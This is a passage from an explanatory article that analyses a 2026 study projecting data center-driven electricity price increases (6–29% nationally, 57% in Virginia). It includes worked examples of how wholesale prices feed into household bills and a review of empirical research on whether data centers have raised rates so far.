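The study's model also uses large regions. It has 26, while ReEDS, a similar model used in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play appendix* (2026), divides the same part of the country into 134. The study's model treats each region as a single point, so it leaves out any bottlenecks inside the region. Prices near a cluster of data centers could therefore rise by more than the study's regional average, and prices elsewhere in the region by less.

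Schivley and colleagues assume that demand stays fixed until power costs $5,000 per megawatt-hour. *Economic rationale of the TIMES modeling approach*, also from the TIMES documentation, describes an alternative in which demand falls as prices rise. Cryptocurrency miners have a reason to respond this way, because they lose money when electricity costs more than the coins they earn. Some data centers can also delay part of their work.

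Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026), in *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions*, modeled this kind of delay in the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the western grid. The delay lowered costs in every scenario by moving demand away from peak hours. In the example, if data centers cut their use by 2 GW when demand reached 20 GW, the gas plants could meet the remaining demand and the coal plants would not be needed. If data centers are flexible, the 2026 study probably overstates the price increase.

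The choice of Temoa over a similar program probably matters less than any of this. When Schivley and colleagues gave the four programs the same data and settings, their total costs differed by only 0.2% to 0.3%. This doesn't rule out larger differences in marginal prices, which are much less stable than total costs. In the example, moving demand from just below 18 GW to just above it raises the price by 40% but hardly changes the total cost.

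Johnson said in the release that the 2026 team still found substantial increases when it varied the price of gas and the cost of new gas plants, so the result is less likely to depend on one convenient input. These checks don't test the assumptions about competition or foresight, which stay the same whatever gas costs.

The study's prices don't account for the local network or the way regulators divide costs among customers, and either could raise or lower a household's bill. A data center may need new substations and lines, but it can also help pay for existing ones. A report by the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, discussed in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* (Roberts, 2026), found that a large new user could cut other customers' rates by up to 6% or raise them by up to 9%. Most of the difference depends on regulators' decisions, such as the minimum bill a data center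 has to pay.

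## Where does the increase reach 57%, and why?

The 57% increase is for Virginia, according to Bove. The abstract mentions only "some regions", but Virginia is almost certainly right. It also had the largest increase in the 2025 white paper, and Johnson used it in NC State's release as his example of a place where prices jump because companies are building so many data centers.

The figure probably doesn't cover all of Virginia. Wade and colleagues reported the white paper's increase for "Central and Northern Virginia", and their regions cross state lines. Part of southwestern Virginia gets its power from a utility that also serves West Virginia, so that area may be in a different region with a smaller increase.

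Besides Virginia, NC State lists New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Ohio, West Virginia, Maryland, Delaware, eastern North Carolina and west Texas as the areas with the largest increases, but it doesn't give separate figures for them. Most are served by PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In the white paper, one region consists mainly of parts of Virginia, and two neighboring regions cover all of Pennsylvania, Maryland, Delaware, New Jersey, Ohio and West Virginia. Eastern North Carolina may belong to the Virginia region, because Virginia's largest utility also serves the northeastern corner of North Carolina. The ten areas, including Virginia, could therefore correspond to as few as five of the model's 26 regions.

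### How Virginia's data centers raise prices in other states

The additional 100 TWh that the white paper assigned to Central and Northern Virginia equals 11.4 gigawatts (GW) running day and night. Bove reports that renewable development in Virginia is slow or constrained, so old fossil-fuel plants stay open longer and the state imports more power from its neighbors. Both raise wholesale prices, and the imports raise them outside Virginia too.

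Suppose Virginia uses 12 GW, and its own plants supply 10 GW of that for $30 per megawatt-hour or less. It imports the other 2 GW from a neighboring region, where gas plants also set the price at $30. New data centers in Virginia then add 2 GW of demand, so Virginia imports 4 GW. The neighbor's gas plants can't meet the extra demand, so its coal plants start up, and the price rises to $42 in both regions. Customers in the neighboring region pay 40% more, although nobody has built a data center there.

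If Virginia adds another 2 GW but the power lines can carry only 5 GW, the last gigawatt has to come from old oil-burning turbines in Virginia that cost $70 to run. Virginia's price rises to $70, while the neighbor's stays at $42. Something like this probably explains why prices rise across much of PJM but rise most in Virginia.

In the white paper's results, the Virginia region imports gas-fired power from the region to its east and coal-fired power from the region to its west. Emissions in the western region rise by about a seventh, from 0.42 to 0.48 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The 2026 abstract describes coal-fired generation rebounding to meet demand in Northern Virginia, but much of that coal may burn in Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia.

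According to *Rising Demand, Rising Stakes for the Electricity Grid* (DeCarolis, 2025), the 25 GW of coal plants that the white paper expected to stay open are in parts of the PJM region. If these plants ran at half their capacity on average, they would generate about 110 TWh a year, slightly more than the additional demand in Central and Northern Virginia.

Other research supports the idea that existing plants will meet much of the new demand. Rhodium Group modeled the grid with connection backlogs and the gas turbine shortage included, and found that raising data center demand above its baseline barely changes grid capacity through 2030. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) compares a power system that can add plants with one that can't. Without new plants, the system relies more on existing coal plants and older, less efficient gas plants. If companies can build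 new gas plants, those run first because they use less fuel per megawatt-hour.

Customers in neighboring states can also pay through a shared utility. *Virginia's data center boom is raising West Virginia's electricity bills* (Todd and Adams, 2026) reports that the same company serves both states, which makes it hard to lower bills in West Virginia.

### Why Texas is different

TechRadar named Virginia and Texas as the hardest-hit states and partly blamed limited renewable resources. But NC State's list includes only the western part of Texas, and the state has plenty of wind and sun. An MIT modeling summary, *flexible data centers and grid lower costs higher emissions*, projects that wind and solar will supply 54% of Texas's electricity and that renewables will have a lower share in the Mid-Atlantic, where some coal plants stay open.

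Even so, in the 2026 study, Texas meets new demand mainly with natural gas. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026), which models Texas separately, suggests why. Its cheapest plan adds 55.7 GW of gas plants, 35.6 GW of solar and 19.2 GW of storage by 2031, but no wind, nuclear or coal. Generating capacity grows by 84%, while transmission capacity grows by only 1%. Most of the new data centers are near Dallas, Austin, Houston and San Antonio, and building gas and solar plants near those cities costs less than building lines to better but more remote renewable sites. A line also takes three years to build, compared with one year for a solar farm.

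If a region can keep adding gas plants that cost about as much to run as its existing ones, its electricity price rises less than if old coal plants had to meet the demand. This probably protects most of Texas from an increase like Virginia's. But 55.7 GW is a lot of gas capacity to build by 2031 when turbine makers have three-year backlogs. If Texas gets fewer turbines than it needs, its prices could rise more than this kind of model predicts.

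West Texas may be on the list because its prices start low. It has a lot of wind power, and the lines to the cities can't always carry all of it. Suppose wind sets the price at zero for 40% of the year, gas sets it at $30 the rest of the time, and demand is constant. The average price is $18. If new data centers use the surplus wind and the price is zero for only 10% of the year, the average rises to $27, a 50% increase, even though the region uses no plant more expensive than gas. A similar percentage increase in Virginia would cost customers more if prices there were already higher.

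### Gas prices and the cost of turbines

According to the abstract, the results are highly sensitive to the price of natural gas. Cheap gas lowers emissions before any data centers are added, because gas plants replace coal plants. But it also makes the increase in emissions from data centers larger.

For example, a region might have 8 GW of gas plants and 4 GW of coal plants that cost $42 per megawatt-hour to run. It needs 7 GW from these plants before data centers add another 3 GW of demand. In this example, coal plants emit one metric ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas plants emit 0.4.

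| | Gas plants cost $25 to run | Gas plants cost $45 to run |
|---|---|---|
| Price before and after | $25, then $42 | $45 both times |
| Price increase | 68% | 0% |
| Hourly emissions before and after | 2,800 tons, then 5,200 | 5,200 tons, then 6,400 |
| Increase in hourly emissions | 2,400 tons | 1,200 tons |

When gas is cheap, gas plants are already running at almost full capacity, so most of the extra power for data centers comes from coal. When gas is expensive, coal plants are already running, and gas supplies the extra power. Electricity is cheaper and cleaner with cheap gas, both before and after the data centers arrive, but the increases in cost and emissions are much larger.

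In the 2026 study, expensive gas also shifts more of the new demand to wind and solar, which further limits the increase in emissions. The abstract doesn't break down the price increases by gas price. If they follow the pattern in the example, the highest percentages may come from scenarios where electricity is already fairly cheap.

Johnson also mentioned uncertainty about the cost of gas turbines. In the previous section's example, a new gas plant running all year needed $47.12 per megawatt-hour, and an old coal plant needed $46.57. If more expensive turbines raised the gas plant's fixed cost from $150,000 to $200,000 a year per megawatt, it would need $52.83, and the coal plant could stay open even if its own costs rose by several dollars per megawatt-hour. If the fixed cost fell to $120,000, the gas plant would need only $43.70 and could replace the coal plant.

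But cheaper turbines help only if utilities can get them in time, which limits how much they could lower prices by 2030.

### Restoring federal incentives

The researchers found that restoring federal incentives for renewable electricity would reduce the effect of data centers on costs and emissions. According to Bove, gas supplies about 70% of the added generation without the incentives, and coal, wind and solar supply the rest. With the incentives, gas supplies about 41%, wind 29% and solar 15%.

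TechRadar's figures, which it mistakenly applied to the whole country's energy, are 64% to 76% for gas, 12% to 14% for coal, 7% to 12% for wind and 5% to 12% for solar. The middle of the gas range is 70%, so the figures almost certainly come from the scenarios without incentives. In that case, incentives raise the combined share of wind and solar from 12–24% to 44%, mostly by replacing gas. With incentives, coal and all other sources supply the remaining 15%, so coal's share may hardly change.

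The incentives lower wholesale prices by making more wind and solar farms worth building. Suppose a wind farm needs $45 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs, but coal plants set the price at $42, so nobody builds it. A tax credit worth $18 per megawatt-hour over the farm's life lowers the price it needs to $27. A developer then builds it, and the region doesn't need the coal plants when the wind is strong. Taxpayers cover the $18, which doesn't appear in the wholesale price. The country as a whole therefore saves less than the fall in price suggests, unless one counts the benefits of lower emissions.

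### Building data centers in more places

If companies spread new data centers more widely, the highest regional increases fall, but the national average hardly changes. Johnson said that Virginia wouldn't be hit as hard but that prices would still go up for everyone.

Suppose two regions each use 20 GW at $30 per megawatt-hour. If 4 GW of data centers are all built in one region, its price rises to $45, and the other's rises to $33 because the two regions trade power. If each region gets 2 GW instead, both prices rise to $39. The largest increase falls from 50% to 30%, but the average increase across both regions falls only from 32% to 30%. Customers in the second region have little reason to welcome the change, because their increase triples from 10% to 30%.

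TechRadar reported that spreading data centers evenly could largely eliminate regional price increases but would raise total emissions. The first claim is too optimistic, since the abstract describes only smaller regional spikes. It doesn't mention any effect of siting on emissions.

Spreading data centers evenly can also put some of them where the grid lacks room. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* compares announced locations for 49 GW of new data center demand in 2030 with locations chosen for spare capacity. It allows data centers to cut their use when the grid is strained by up to 0.1% of their annual energy, equivalent to a complete shutdown for about nine hours a year. With the announced locations, existing plants still can't meet demand in six regions: Texas, the South Atlantic, the Ohio Valley, the Pacific and two parts of the Midwest. Moving data centers away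 from these regions might lower the national average more than spreading them evenly would, though the 2026 study doesn't appear to have tested this.

### Which assumptions produce 6%, 29% and 57%?

Neither the abstract nor NC State's release identifies the scenario behind any of the three figures. Where data centers are built has little effect on the national average, so it can't explain much of the gap between 6% and 29%. The 6% most likely comes from a scenario with slower growth in demand, restored incentives or both, and the 29% from one with rapid growth and no incentives. The gas price could push either figure up or down.

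The 57% increase in Virginia almost certainly comes from a scenario in which data centers remain concentrated there. That scenario probably also includes rapid growth without incentives, but it may not be the one that produces the 29% national increase.

### Why is the figure so much higher than in 2025?

The 2025 white paper's largest regional increase was a little over 25%, less than half the new figure.

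| | 2025 white paper | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| National average price increase | 8% | 6%–29% |
| Largest regional price increase | Over 25% | 57% |
| Federal clean energy incentives | Continue | Restored in separate scenarios |
| Main response in Texas | More wind power and transmission | Mainly gas |
| Increase in power sector CO2 emissions | 30% | Up to 28% |

Part of the difference arises because the white paper reported a single increase for each region, while 57% is the highest regional increase across a range of scenarios. A range would have had a higher maximum than the white paper's figure even if nothing else had changed. The white paper's national increase of 8% is near the bottom of the new range.

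The loss of federal incentives is another likely cause. DeCarolis described them as "at risk" in June 2025, and Congress repealed much of the support the following month. (Bove dates the repeal to 2026.) The clearest sign of the repeal's effect is in Texas. In the white paper, which included the incentives, Texas built transmission lines and used more wind power for data centers. In the 2026 study, Texas relies mainly on gas.

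The incentives probably explain less of the change in Virginia, which has fewer good options for wind and solar. Even with the incentives, the white paper projected a larger increase there than anywhere else. The incentives could still help Virginia indirectly by making power from neighboring states cheaper.

The repeal may also have less effect by 2030 than a scenario with no incentives suggests. Wind and solar projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 can still qualify for the tax credits, and many will be running by 2030.

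Higher demand probably matters too, since the 2026 study's high case seems to exceed the white paper's projection. If miners used 50 TWh in 2023, the white paper's curves show data centers and mining together using about 730 to 810 TWh in 2030, which is 500 to 585 TWh more than in 2023. If the 20% in press reports means 1,000 TWh, demand in the study's high case grows by about 775 TWh, roughly a third to a half more than in the white paper.

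The top of the national range is more than three times the white paper's 8%. Demand could still account for much of the difference, because prices don't rise in proportion to demand. But the researchers would have to change demand and incentives one at a time to show how much each contributes. According to the abstract, restoring the incentives would "dampen" the cost, which could mean a small reduction or a large one.

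The percentage increases in carbon dioxide emissions are similar, at 30% in the white paper and up to 28% in the 2026 study, but they are measured from different baselines. In the white paper, the increase was 275 million metric tons a year, so emissions without data center growth must have been about 920 million. That baseline is probably higher in the 2026 study's scenarios without incentives. If it were 1,200 million, for example, a 28% increase would be 336 million metric tons, more than the white paper's 275 million.

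## What would a 57% wholesale increase do to a household bill?

A 57% increase in the wholesale price would add about $34, or 23%, to a $150 monthly bill if wholesale power makes up 40% of the bill and the customer pays the whole increase. Someone who took the headlines to mean that the whole bill would rise 57% would expect an extra $85.50. The $34 and the other bill estimates below are illustrations, not findings of the 2026 study.

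The formula is

percentage change in bill = wholesale share of the bill × pass-through × percentage change in wholesale price

Pass-through is the share of a change in wholesale cost that reaches customers' bills. If wholesale costs make up 40% of a household's bill and pass-through is full, a 57% wholesale increase raises the bill by 22.8% (0.40 × 1 × 57%). This assumes the household's electricity use and every other charge stay the same.

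### How much of a bill is wholesale power?

Generation probably makes up a smaller share of a household's bill than the American Public Power Association's average of 58%. If that average applies to the retail price across all customers, which was 13.63 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, generation costs 7.9 cents. Households pay more than factories for delivery, so the same 7.9 cents is 46% of the 17.30 cents they pay. The industrial price, which is usually close to the wholesale price, is 50% of the household price, which suggests a similar share.

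Even these shares may be too high for converting a change in locational marginal price into a change in a household bill, because they include the full cost of owning power plants, some of which customers pay through capacity charges or regulated rates. A wholesale price of $43 per megawatt-hour, or 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, would be only 25% of the average household price.

Generation's share of a Virginia bill depends on the state's retail rates and plant costs, so a national average is a poor guide. A household can get a better figure from its bill if the utility lists generation or supply separately, though some utilities include transmission in that charge.

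With full pass-through, a $150 monthly bill would rise by these amounts:

| Wholesale share of the bill | 6% wholesale increase | 29% wholesale increase | 57% wholesale increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.25 (1.5%) | $10.88 (7.3%) | $21.38 (14.3%) |
| 40% | $3.60 (2.4%) | $17.40 (11.6%) | $34.20 (22.8%) |
| 50% | $4.50 (3.0%) | $21.75 (14.5%) | $42.75 (28.5%) |

The 57% column applies only to the worst-hit region. Nationally, the study's range of 6% to 29% would add about 2% to 12% to a household bill if wholesale power makes up 40% of it. A $150 bill is close to the 2024 US household average of $142 a month, according to EIA data in Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers*.

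Households can reduce the effect by using less electricity. If a household's bill would have risen from $150 to $184.20, cutting its use by 5% would bring the bill to about $175, an increase of 17% instead of 23%. This assumes the whole bill is charged by the kilowatt-hour. A fixed monthly charge would make the saving smaller.

The effect on household bills also depends on when prices rise. The study's regional price is an average over all demand, including data centers that run around the clock, while homes use more of their power on hot afternoons and in the evening. If prices rise most at those times, the cost of supplying homes will rise by more than the regional average.

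### Utilities that own power plants

The assumption that a supplier passes the whole increase on to customers is most realistic when the supplier buys all its power in the market. If a household pays $150 a month for one megawatt-hour, and $60 of that is the wholesale price, a 57% increase raises the wholesale price to $94.20. The supplier then has to collect another $34.20 a month from the household.

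A wholesale increase has less effect on bills when a utility owns plants, because it buys less power in the market. Suppose a utility's plants generate 80% of its customers' power at a running cost of $45 per megawatt-hour, and it buys the rest. When the market price rises from $60 to $94.20, its average cost rises from $48 to $54.84. If its customers also start with a $150 bill for one megawatt-hour, which covers the cost of the plants as well as the fuel, the bill rises by $6.84, or 4.6%. The pass-through is 20% of the $34.20 market increase, because the utility buys 20% of its power there.

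This protection weakens if the utility also has to supply the new data centers. If the data centers increase its sales by a third and its own plants can't generate more, it has to buy 40% of its power instead of 20%, and its average cost rises to $64.68. If regulators spread that cost evenly over all customers, the household's bill rises by $16.68, or 11%, and the pass-through is 49%.

Virginia's largest utility, Dominion Energy, owns power plants and charges regulated rates, so the second and third calculations are closer to most Virginians' situation than the first. A 57% increase in the market price would probably raise their bills by less than 23% through the cost of energy alone. But in the model, the Virginia region also imports more power as data centers grow, so utilities have to buy more at the higher price. If they build plants to avoid this, customers may have to pay for the plants.

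### How long it takes

Retail rates typically change only every few years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some costs reach customers sooner through fuel adjustment riders, charges that utilities can change between rate cases as fuel costs change. Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that gas price increases reach customers this way, while decreases reach them more slowly and less fully. They attribute this partly to regulatory delays and to utilities' practice of fixing fuel prices in advance.

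Long-term contracts also spread an increase over several years. If a supplier buys power on three-year contracts and renews a third of them each year, a sudden 57% rise adds $11.40 to the monthly bill in the first year, $22.80 in the second and the full $34.20 in the third. A household's bill in 2030 could therefore depend partly on wholesale prices from 2028 and 2029. The delay helps customers if the price soon falls again, but it doesn't protect them from a lasting increase.

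### Capacity charges and new power lines

In PJM, capacity charges can raise a bill even if the price of energy doesn't change. Pew Research Center cites estimates that higher capacity costs would add $18 a month to the average household bill in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio.

Simply adding such amounts to the $34 would be a mistake, because the model's hourly prices probably already include some of the same costs.

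New power lines can raise or lower the bill. Suppose a utility's network costs $600 million a year and it sells 10 terawatt-hours, which works out to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 terawatt-hours. If the lines and substations to serve it cost $60 million a year, the average network cost falls to 5.5 cents, and a household that uses one megawatt-hour a month saves $5 a month. If they cost $180 million a year, the average rises to 6.5 cents and the household pays $5 a month more.

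The break-even point is $120 million, or 6 cents for each new kilowatt-hour. The example assumes that everyone pays the same network charge per kilowatt-hour, but regulators can set a different one for data centers. EPRI applies the same break-even test to the whole power system. New demand lowers average prices if the long-run cost of serving it is below the current average cost, and raises them if it is above.

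Some utilities predict savings. The Indiana utility NIPSCO estimates that its data center agreements could eventually save residential customers $7 to $9 a month, ConsumerAffairs reports in its August 2026 article *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?* Each gigawatt of new data centers in California could lower Pacific Gas and Electric's average household bill by 1% to 2%, according to a study that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite.

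If wholesale power makes up 40% of the bill, a saving of $7 to $9 would more than cancel a 6% wholesale increase and offset about half of a 29% increase, but it would leave most of a 57% increase in place. The savings also depend on companies building the data centers they have planned. If a utility builds lines for a project that never opens, it is left with the extra costs without the extra sales.

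### Why the result isn't a forecast of the 2030 bill

Because the 57% is measured against the no-growth case, the formula doesn't give the change from today's bill. In this example, the wholesale price would have fallen by 2030 without new data centers, but delivery costs would have risen:

| Part of the monthly bill | Today | 2030, no-growth case | 2030 with data center growth |
|---|---|---|---|
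| Wholesale power | $60 | $50 | $78.50 |
| Delivery and other charges | $90 | $110 | $110 |
| Total | $150 | $160 | $188.50 |

The household's bill rises by $38.50, or 26%, from today. Data centers account for $28.50 of that, which is 18% of the no-growth bill. Other factors account for the remaining $10.

If expensive gas had instead raised the no-growth wholesale cost to $75, the same 57% increase would bring it to $117.75 and the total bill to $227.75. That is 52% above today's bill but only 23% above the no-growth bill of $185.

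The formula should therefore use the wholesale share of the 2030 no-growth bill, which is 31% in the table, compared with 40% today. If delivery costs keep growing faster than generation costs, the wholesale share will shrink, and a given percentage increase in wholesale prices will raise bills by a smaller percentage.

Other causes can easily raise bills by this much. The average household bill rose 25% between 2014 and 2024, from $114 to $142 a month, and Pew Research Center attributes part of the rise in rates to utilities replacing aging equipment.

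### How 8% of wholesale costs became 8% of bills

The conversion also shows how far wrong the reports of the 2025 white paper were. Wade and colleagues projected an 8% increase in wholesale costs and noted that in most markets customers eventually pay for higher generation costs. But even if a supplier passes on the full dollar increase, the bill rises by a smaller percentage. An extra $4.80 is 8% of a $60 wholesale cost but only 3.2% of a $150 bill.

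The heading of Carnegie Mellon University's own page about the research changed the meaning of the 8% by presenting it as an increase in bills. It also changed the white paper's "more than 25%" for Central and Northern Virginia to "as much as 25%", which made a minimum into a maximum.

News outlets and researchers repeated the heading's version. Quartz reported that bills were "on track to rise an average of 8% nationwide by 2030", which also leaves out the comparison with a future without data center growth. Pew Research Center described the result as an 8% increase in the average US electricity bill, though it correctly said the increase in Virginia could exceed 25%.

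In August 2026, ConsumerAffairs applied the 8% wholesale increase directly to household bills and calculated that a $150 monthly bill would rise by $12 a month, or $144 a year. For a 25% increase, it gave $37.50 a month, or $450 a year. It cautioned that these figures weren't forecasts of exactly what consumers would pay. But an 8% increase in wholesale costs would raise a bill by 8% only if wholesale power made up the entire bill.

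ConsumerAffairs credits the 8% figure to Pew and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares reports for members of Congress, but the body of its article credits only Pew. ConsumerAffairs most likely took its wording from Pew, and the misreading probably didn't start with CRS. The May 2026 CRS report on data centers' energy use explains how new demand can raise or lower rates, much as ConsumerAffairs does, but its discussion of prices doesn't include the 8% figure. A later CRS report, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), correctly describes the 8% as an increase in generation costs, but it came out on 1 September, after the ConsumerAffairs article.

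Suppose wholesale costs make up 40% of a $150 monthly bill and customers bear the full increase. The white paper's 8% increase would then add $4.80 a month, or about $58 a year, and a 25% increase in Virginia would add $15 a month, or $180 a year. The 2026 study's 57% increase would add about $410 a year, which is coincidentally close to the $450 that ConsumerAffairs calculated for Virginia.

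## Have data centers raised electricity prices so far?

American households paid 33% more per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2019, but most of that increase was general inflation. Researchers who have tried to isolate the effect of data centers on household prices estimate anything from a 6% decrease to a 3.6% increase. Most of their data end in 2024, just before prices began to rise faster than inflation.

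The 33% comes from Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a data update published in July. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that commercial prices rose 26% over the same period and industrial prices 27%. After inflation, the average price across all customers was only 3% higher than in 2019, and 6% lower than in 2010.

Nearly all of that 3% came between 2024 and 2025, when real prices rose 2.6%. They had risen about 0.4% over the previous five years combined. Rivera Rivota and colleagues also found that prices largely tracked inflation until 2024 and exceeded it in 2025, for reasons that varied by region.

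Prices kept rising in 2026. The average household price was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July, 4.9% more than a year earlier, according to preliminary EIA figures in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices separately for its inflation index, and its average rose about 4%, from 18.9 to 19.7 cents, according to FRED's *Average Price* (2026). EIA's average is revenue per kilowatt-hour, as reported in its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), so it can rise in a mild month without any rate change, because households use less power but pay the same fixed charges.

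Electricity bills are still near a record low as a share of income, though that share has risen since 2023, especially for the poorest fifth of customers. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, cites a Heatmap Pro poll in which the proportion of people who blamed data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later. The center itself mainly blames wind and solar power.

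### Other reasons for the increase

The states with the largest price increases are mostly not the ones with the most data centers. Between 2019 and 2025, electricity prices after inflation rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, more than 4 cents in Maine, and more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts, Maryland, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Virginia and Texas, which have many data centers, are not among these states.

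In California, Berkeley Lab points to spending on power lines, much of it to prevent wildfires. Maine's customers are paying for repairs after damaging storms in 2024, for credits to subscribers of community solar projects, and for wholesale power, which became more expensive when gas prices rose. Elsewhere, new federal tax credits for existing nuclear reactors lowered generation costs in North Carolina, and Hawaii's utilities benefited from cheaper oil.

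Gas prices and local network costs affected electricity prices in much of the country. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) describes how fracking kept gas cheap in the 2010s, before extreme weather and growing exports of liquefied natural gas made its price volatile. Distribution costs began to grow in the mid-2010s, and spending rose significantly after 2020. Rhodium Group lists growing electricity demand among the causes of high network spending for 2026 to 2030, but not for 2021 to 2025.

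*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adds the higher cost of labor, materials and borrowing to the list of causes. Beer, Chan and colleagues work for the consulting firm E3. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their review and read it before publication. Their list of causes is close to Berkeley Lab's, so the funding matters less here than it would for an estimate of data centers' own effect on prices.

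More increases are probably coming. Utilities asked regulators for $18 billion in higher revenue in 2025, the most in decades. Regulators approved 64% of the dollar value of such requests between 2021 and 2025.

### How new demand can lower prices

When a utility sells more electricity, it spreads the fixed costs of its power plants and network over more kilowatt-hours, so the average price can fall even if fuel becomes more expensive.

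A hypothetical utility sells 10 terawatt-hours a year. It spends $700 million a year on plants, lines and staff and $400 million on fuel, or 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, so customers pay an average of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then buy another 2 terawatt-hours, and the utility has to run less efficient plants, which raises its average fuel cost by 12.5%, to 4.5 cents. Its total cost rises to $1.24 billion, but that cost is spread over 12 terawatt-hours, so the average price falls by 6%, to 10.3 cents.

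This works only if the utility has spare capacity. If it needs new plants and lines that cost $150 million a year, the average price rises to 11.6 cents. The break-even cost is $80 million a year. The example also assumes that data centers pay the same average price as everyone else.

Falling sales have the opposite effect. If the utility's sales fell to 9 terawatt-hours and fuel still cost 4 cents, the average price would rise to 11.8 cents. Berkeley Lab found that falling sales magnified price increases in California, New York and New England, where many customers have rooftop solar panels. Those customers buy less from the utility, but most of its costs remain.

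The benefit is smaller where independent companies own the power plants, because growth there spreads only the cost of the network.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, give a more exact version of EPRI's break-even test. If companies can build new plants freely, lasting growth lowers the average price whenever

cost of the next megawatt-hour + cost of the capacity needed to keep supply reliable < current average cost

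They expect this was true almost everywhere in the United States from 2015 to 2024, the period they studied. A brief rise in demand, as on a hot afternoon, only makes grid operators use more expensive plants. When companies expect demand to last, they build new plants, which often cost less per megawatt-hour than the existing mix.

Watten and colleagues also list the circumstances in which growth raises prices. Turbines and transformers may be scarce, as they are now. Tariffs and stalled federal permits may make new solar and wind farms more expensive. A utility may build for data centers that never open. Even when the data centers do open, customers may pay more for a few years if the utility has to build first.

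### Do growing states have smaller increases?

Growth in electricity demand has generally gone with lower rates. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates* reports that Berkeley Lab researchers found this in October 2025 and reached the same conclusion in a spring 2026 update. Beer and colleagues cite another consulting firm's finding that Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in demand and the smallest increases in rates. Watten and colleagues put Virginia's increase in household prices close to the national average, even though data centers use more than a fifth of the state's electricity.

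Beer and colleagues note that Berkeley Lab's 2025 study didn't find the pattern in the PJM region. PJM is the part of the country that matters most for the 57% figure.

The pattern also doesn't prove that growth holds prices down. Companies that use a lot of electricity prefer places where it is cheap and likely to stay so. High prices reduce demand by driving away factories or making rooftop solar more attractive. Either effect would produce smaller price increases in growing states even if fixed costs didn't matter.

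Watten and colleagues found similar correlations in utilities' accounts. Generation, transmission and distribution costs all rose by a smaller percentage than sales. Within a state, a 10% increase in sales to businesses was associated with households paying about 1% less for the same amount of electricity. This is evidence against the idea that households routinely subsidized growing businesses, but cheap power could have attracted the businesses in the first place.

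### A highway plan as a natural experiment

To separate cause from correlation, Watten and colleagues looked for an instrument, which is something that influences where data centers go but has no other effect on electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in the federal government's 1947 plan. Fiber-optic cables often follow interstates, and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned highway should have attracted more data centers for reasons unrelated to the price of power.

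The researchers first used highway length to predict how much data center capacity each state added, controlling for population, economic output, household electricity sales, year and region. They then related those predictions to the average amount households paid per unit of electricity. The data cover 48 states over ten years, during which companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity. The researchers excluded cryptocurrency mining.

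Their main result is a coefficient of −0.035, which they describe as a 3.5% fall in household prices for each doubling of data center capacity. It is actually a little smaller. In a model of this kind, the effect of a doubling is

2^(−0.035) − 1 = −2.4%

The uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.121 to −0.014, equivalent to a fall of between 8% and 1%.

They also estimate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's price by 6%. They calculate this by multiplying the coefficient by 1.6, which they describe as 160% growth in capacity. But 1.6 is roughly the change in the logarithm of capacity, so capacity became about five times as large. The 6% also uses the coefficient for the whole decade. The coefficient for 2019 to 2024 alone is −0.017, which would give a fall of almost 3%, although that version counts capacity from a later starting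 year.

Simpler methods show almost no effect. When Watten and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, without using the highway plan, a doubling of capacity was associated with a fall in prices of only 0.2%. Comparing year-to-year changes gave zero, which they interpret as a sign that the benefits take time to appear.

### Prices after a data center arrives

*Who Pays for Growth?*, a 2026 working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by Meeks, Pless and colleagues, estimates that the arrival of data centers raises average electricity prices by 2.7% across all customers and by 2.1% for households. The estimates come from matching data center openings between 2010 and 2024 with individual utilities' prices, investments and regulatory records.

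The effect is largest at investor-owned utilities, where it averages 5.6%. EconoTimes reports a smaller effect at publicly owned utilities and no increase at cooperatives. Prices also rise more in states where power plants compete, as would be expected if demand growth in those states spreads only the cost of the network over more sales.

Meeks and colleagues also found a likely cause of the price increase. After data centers arrived, utilities invested more, and regulators authorized larger rate bases, on which investor-owned utilities earn a return. Prices rose less where utilities made better use of their equipment. This is the same cost-spreading that Watten and colleagues describe, but on average it didn't fully offset the cost of the new investment.

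The 2.1% increase is more naturally read as the effect on a utility's household rates when data centers arrive in its territory, although EconoTimes' headline presents it as the effect on US household rates overall. If utilities with data centers served two thirds of American households, for example, the national effect would be 1.4%. Even a 2.1% increase for every household would be about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with a total rise of about 4.3 cents between 2019 and 2025.

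In *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* (2026), Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng compared counties in the three years before and after each data center opening between 2010 and 2024. They used counties without a data center to estimate what would have happened without the opening.

A utility often charges the same rates in many counties. If a data center raises prices throughout a utility's territory, comparing its county with neighboring ones served by the same utility won't show the increase. Yue and Zeng therefore got their clearest results from counties that share a utility with few others. Average prices there rose by about 5%, with increases of 6.6% for industry and 3.6% for households. The estimates were weaker elsewhere. A small utility may have less spare capacity for a large new customer, so the 5% may not apply to a utility as large as Dominion Energy.

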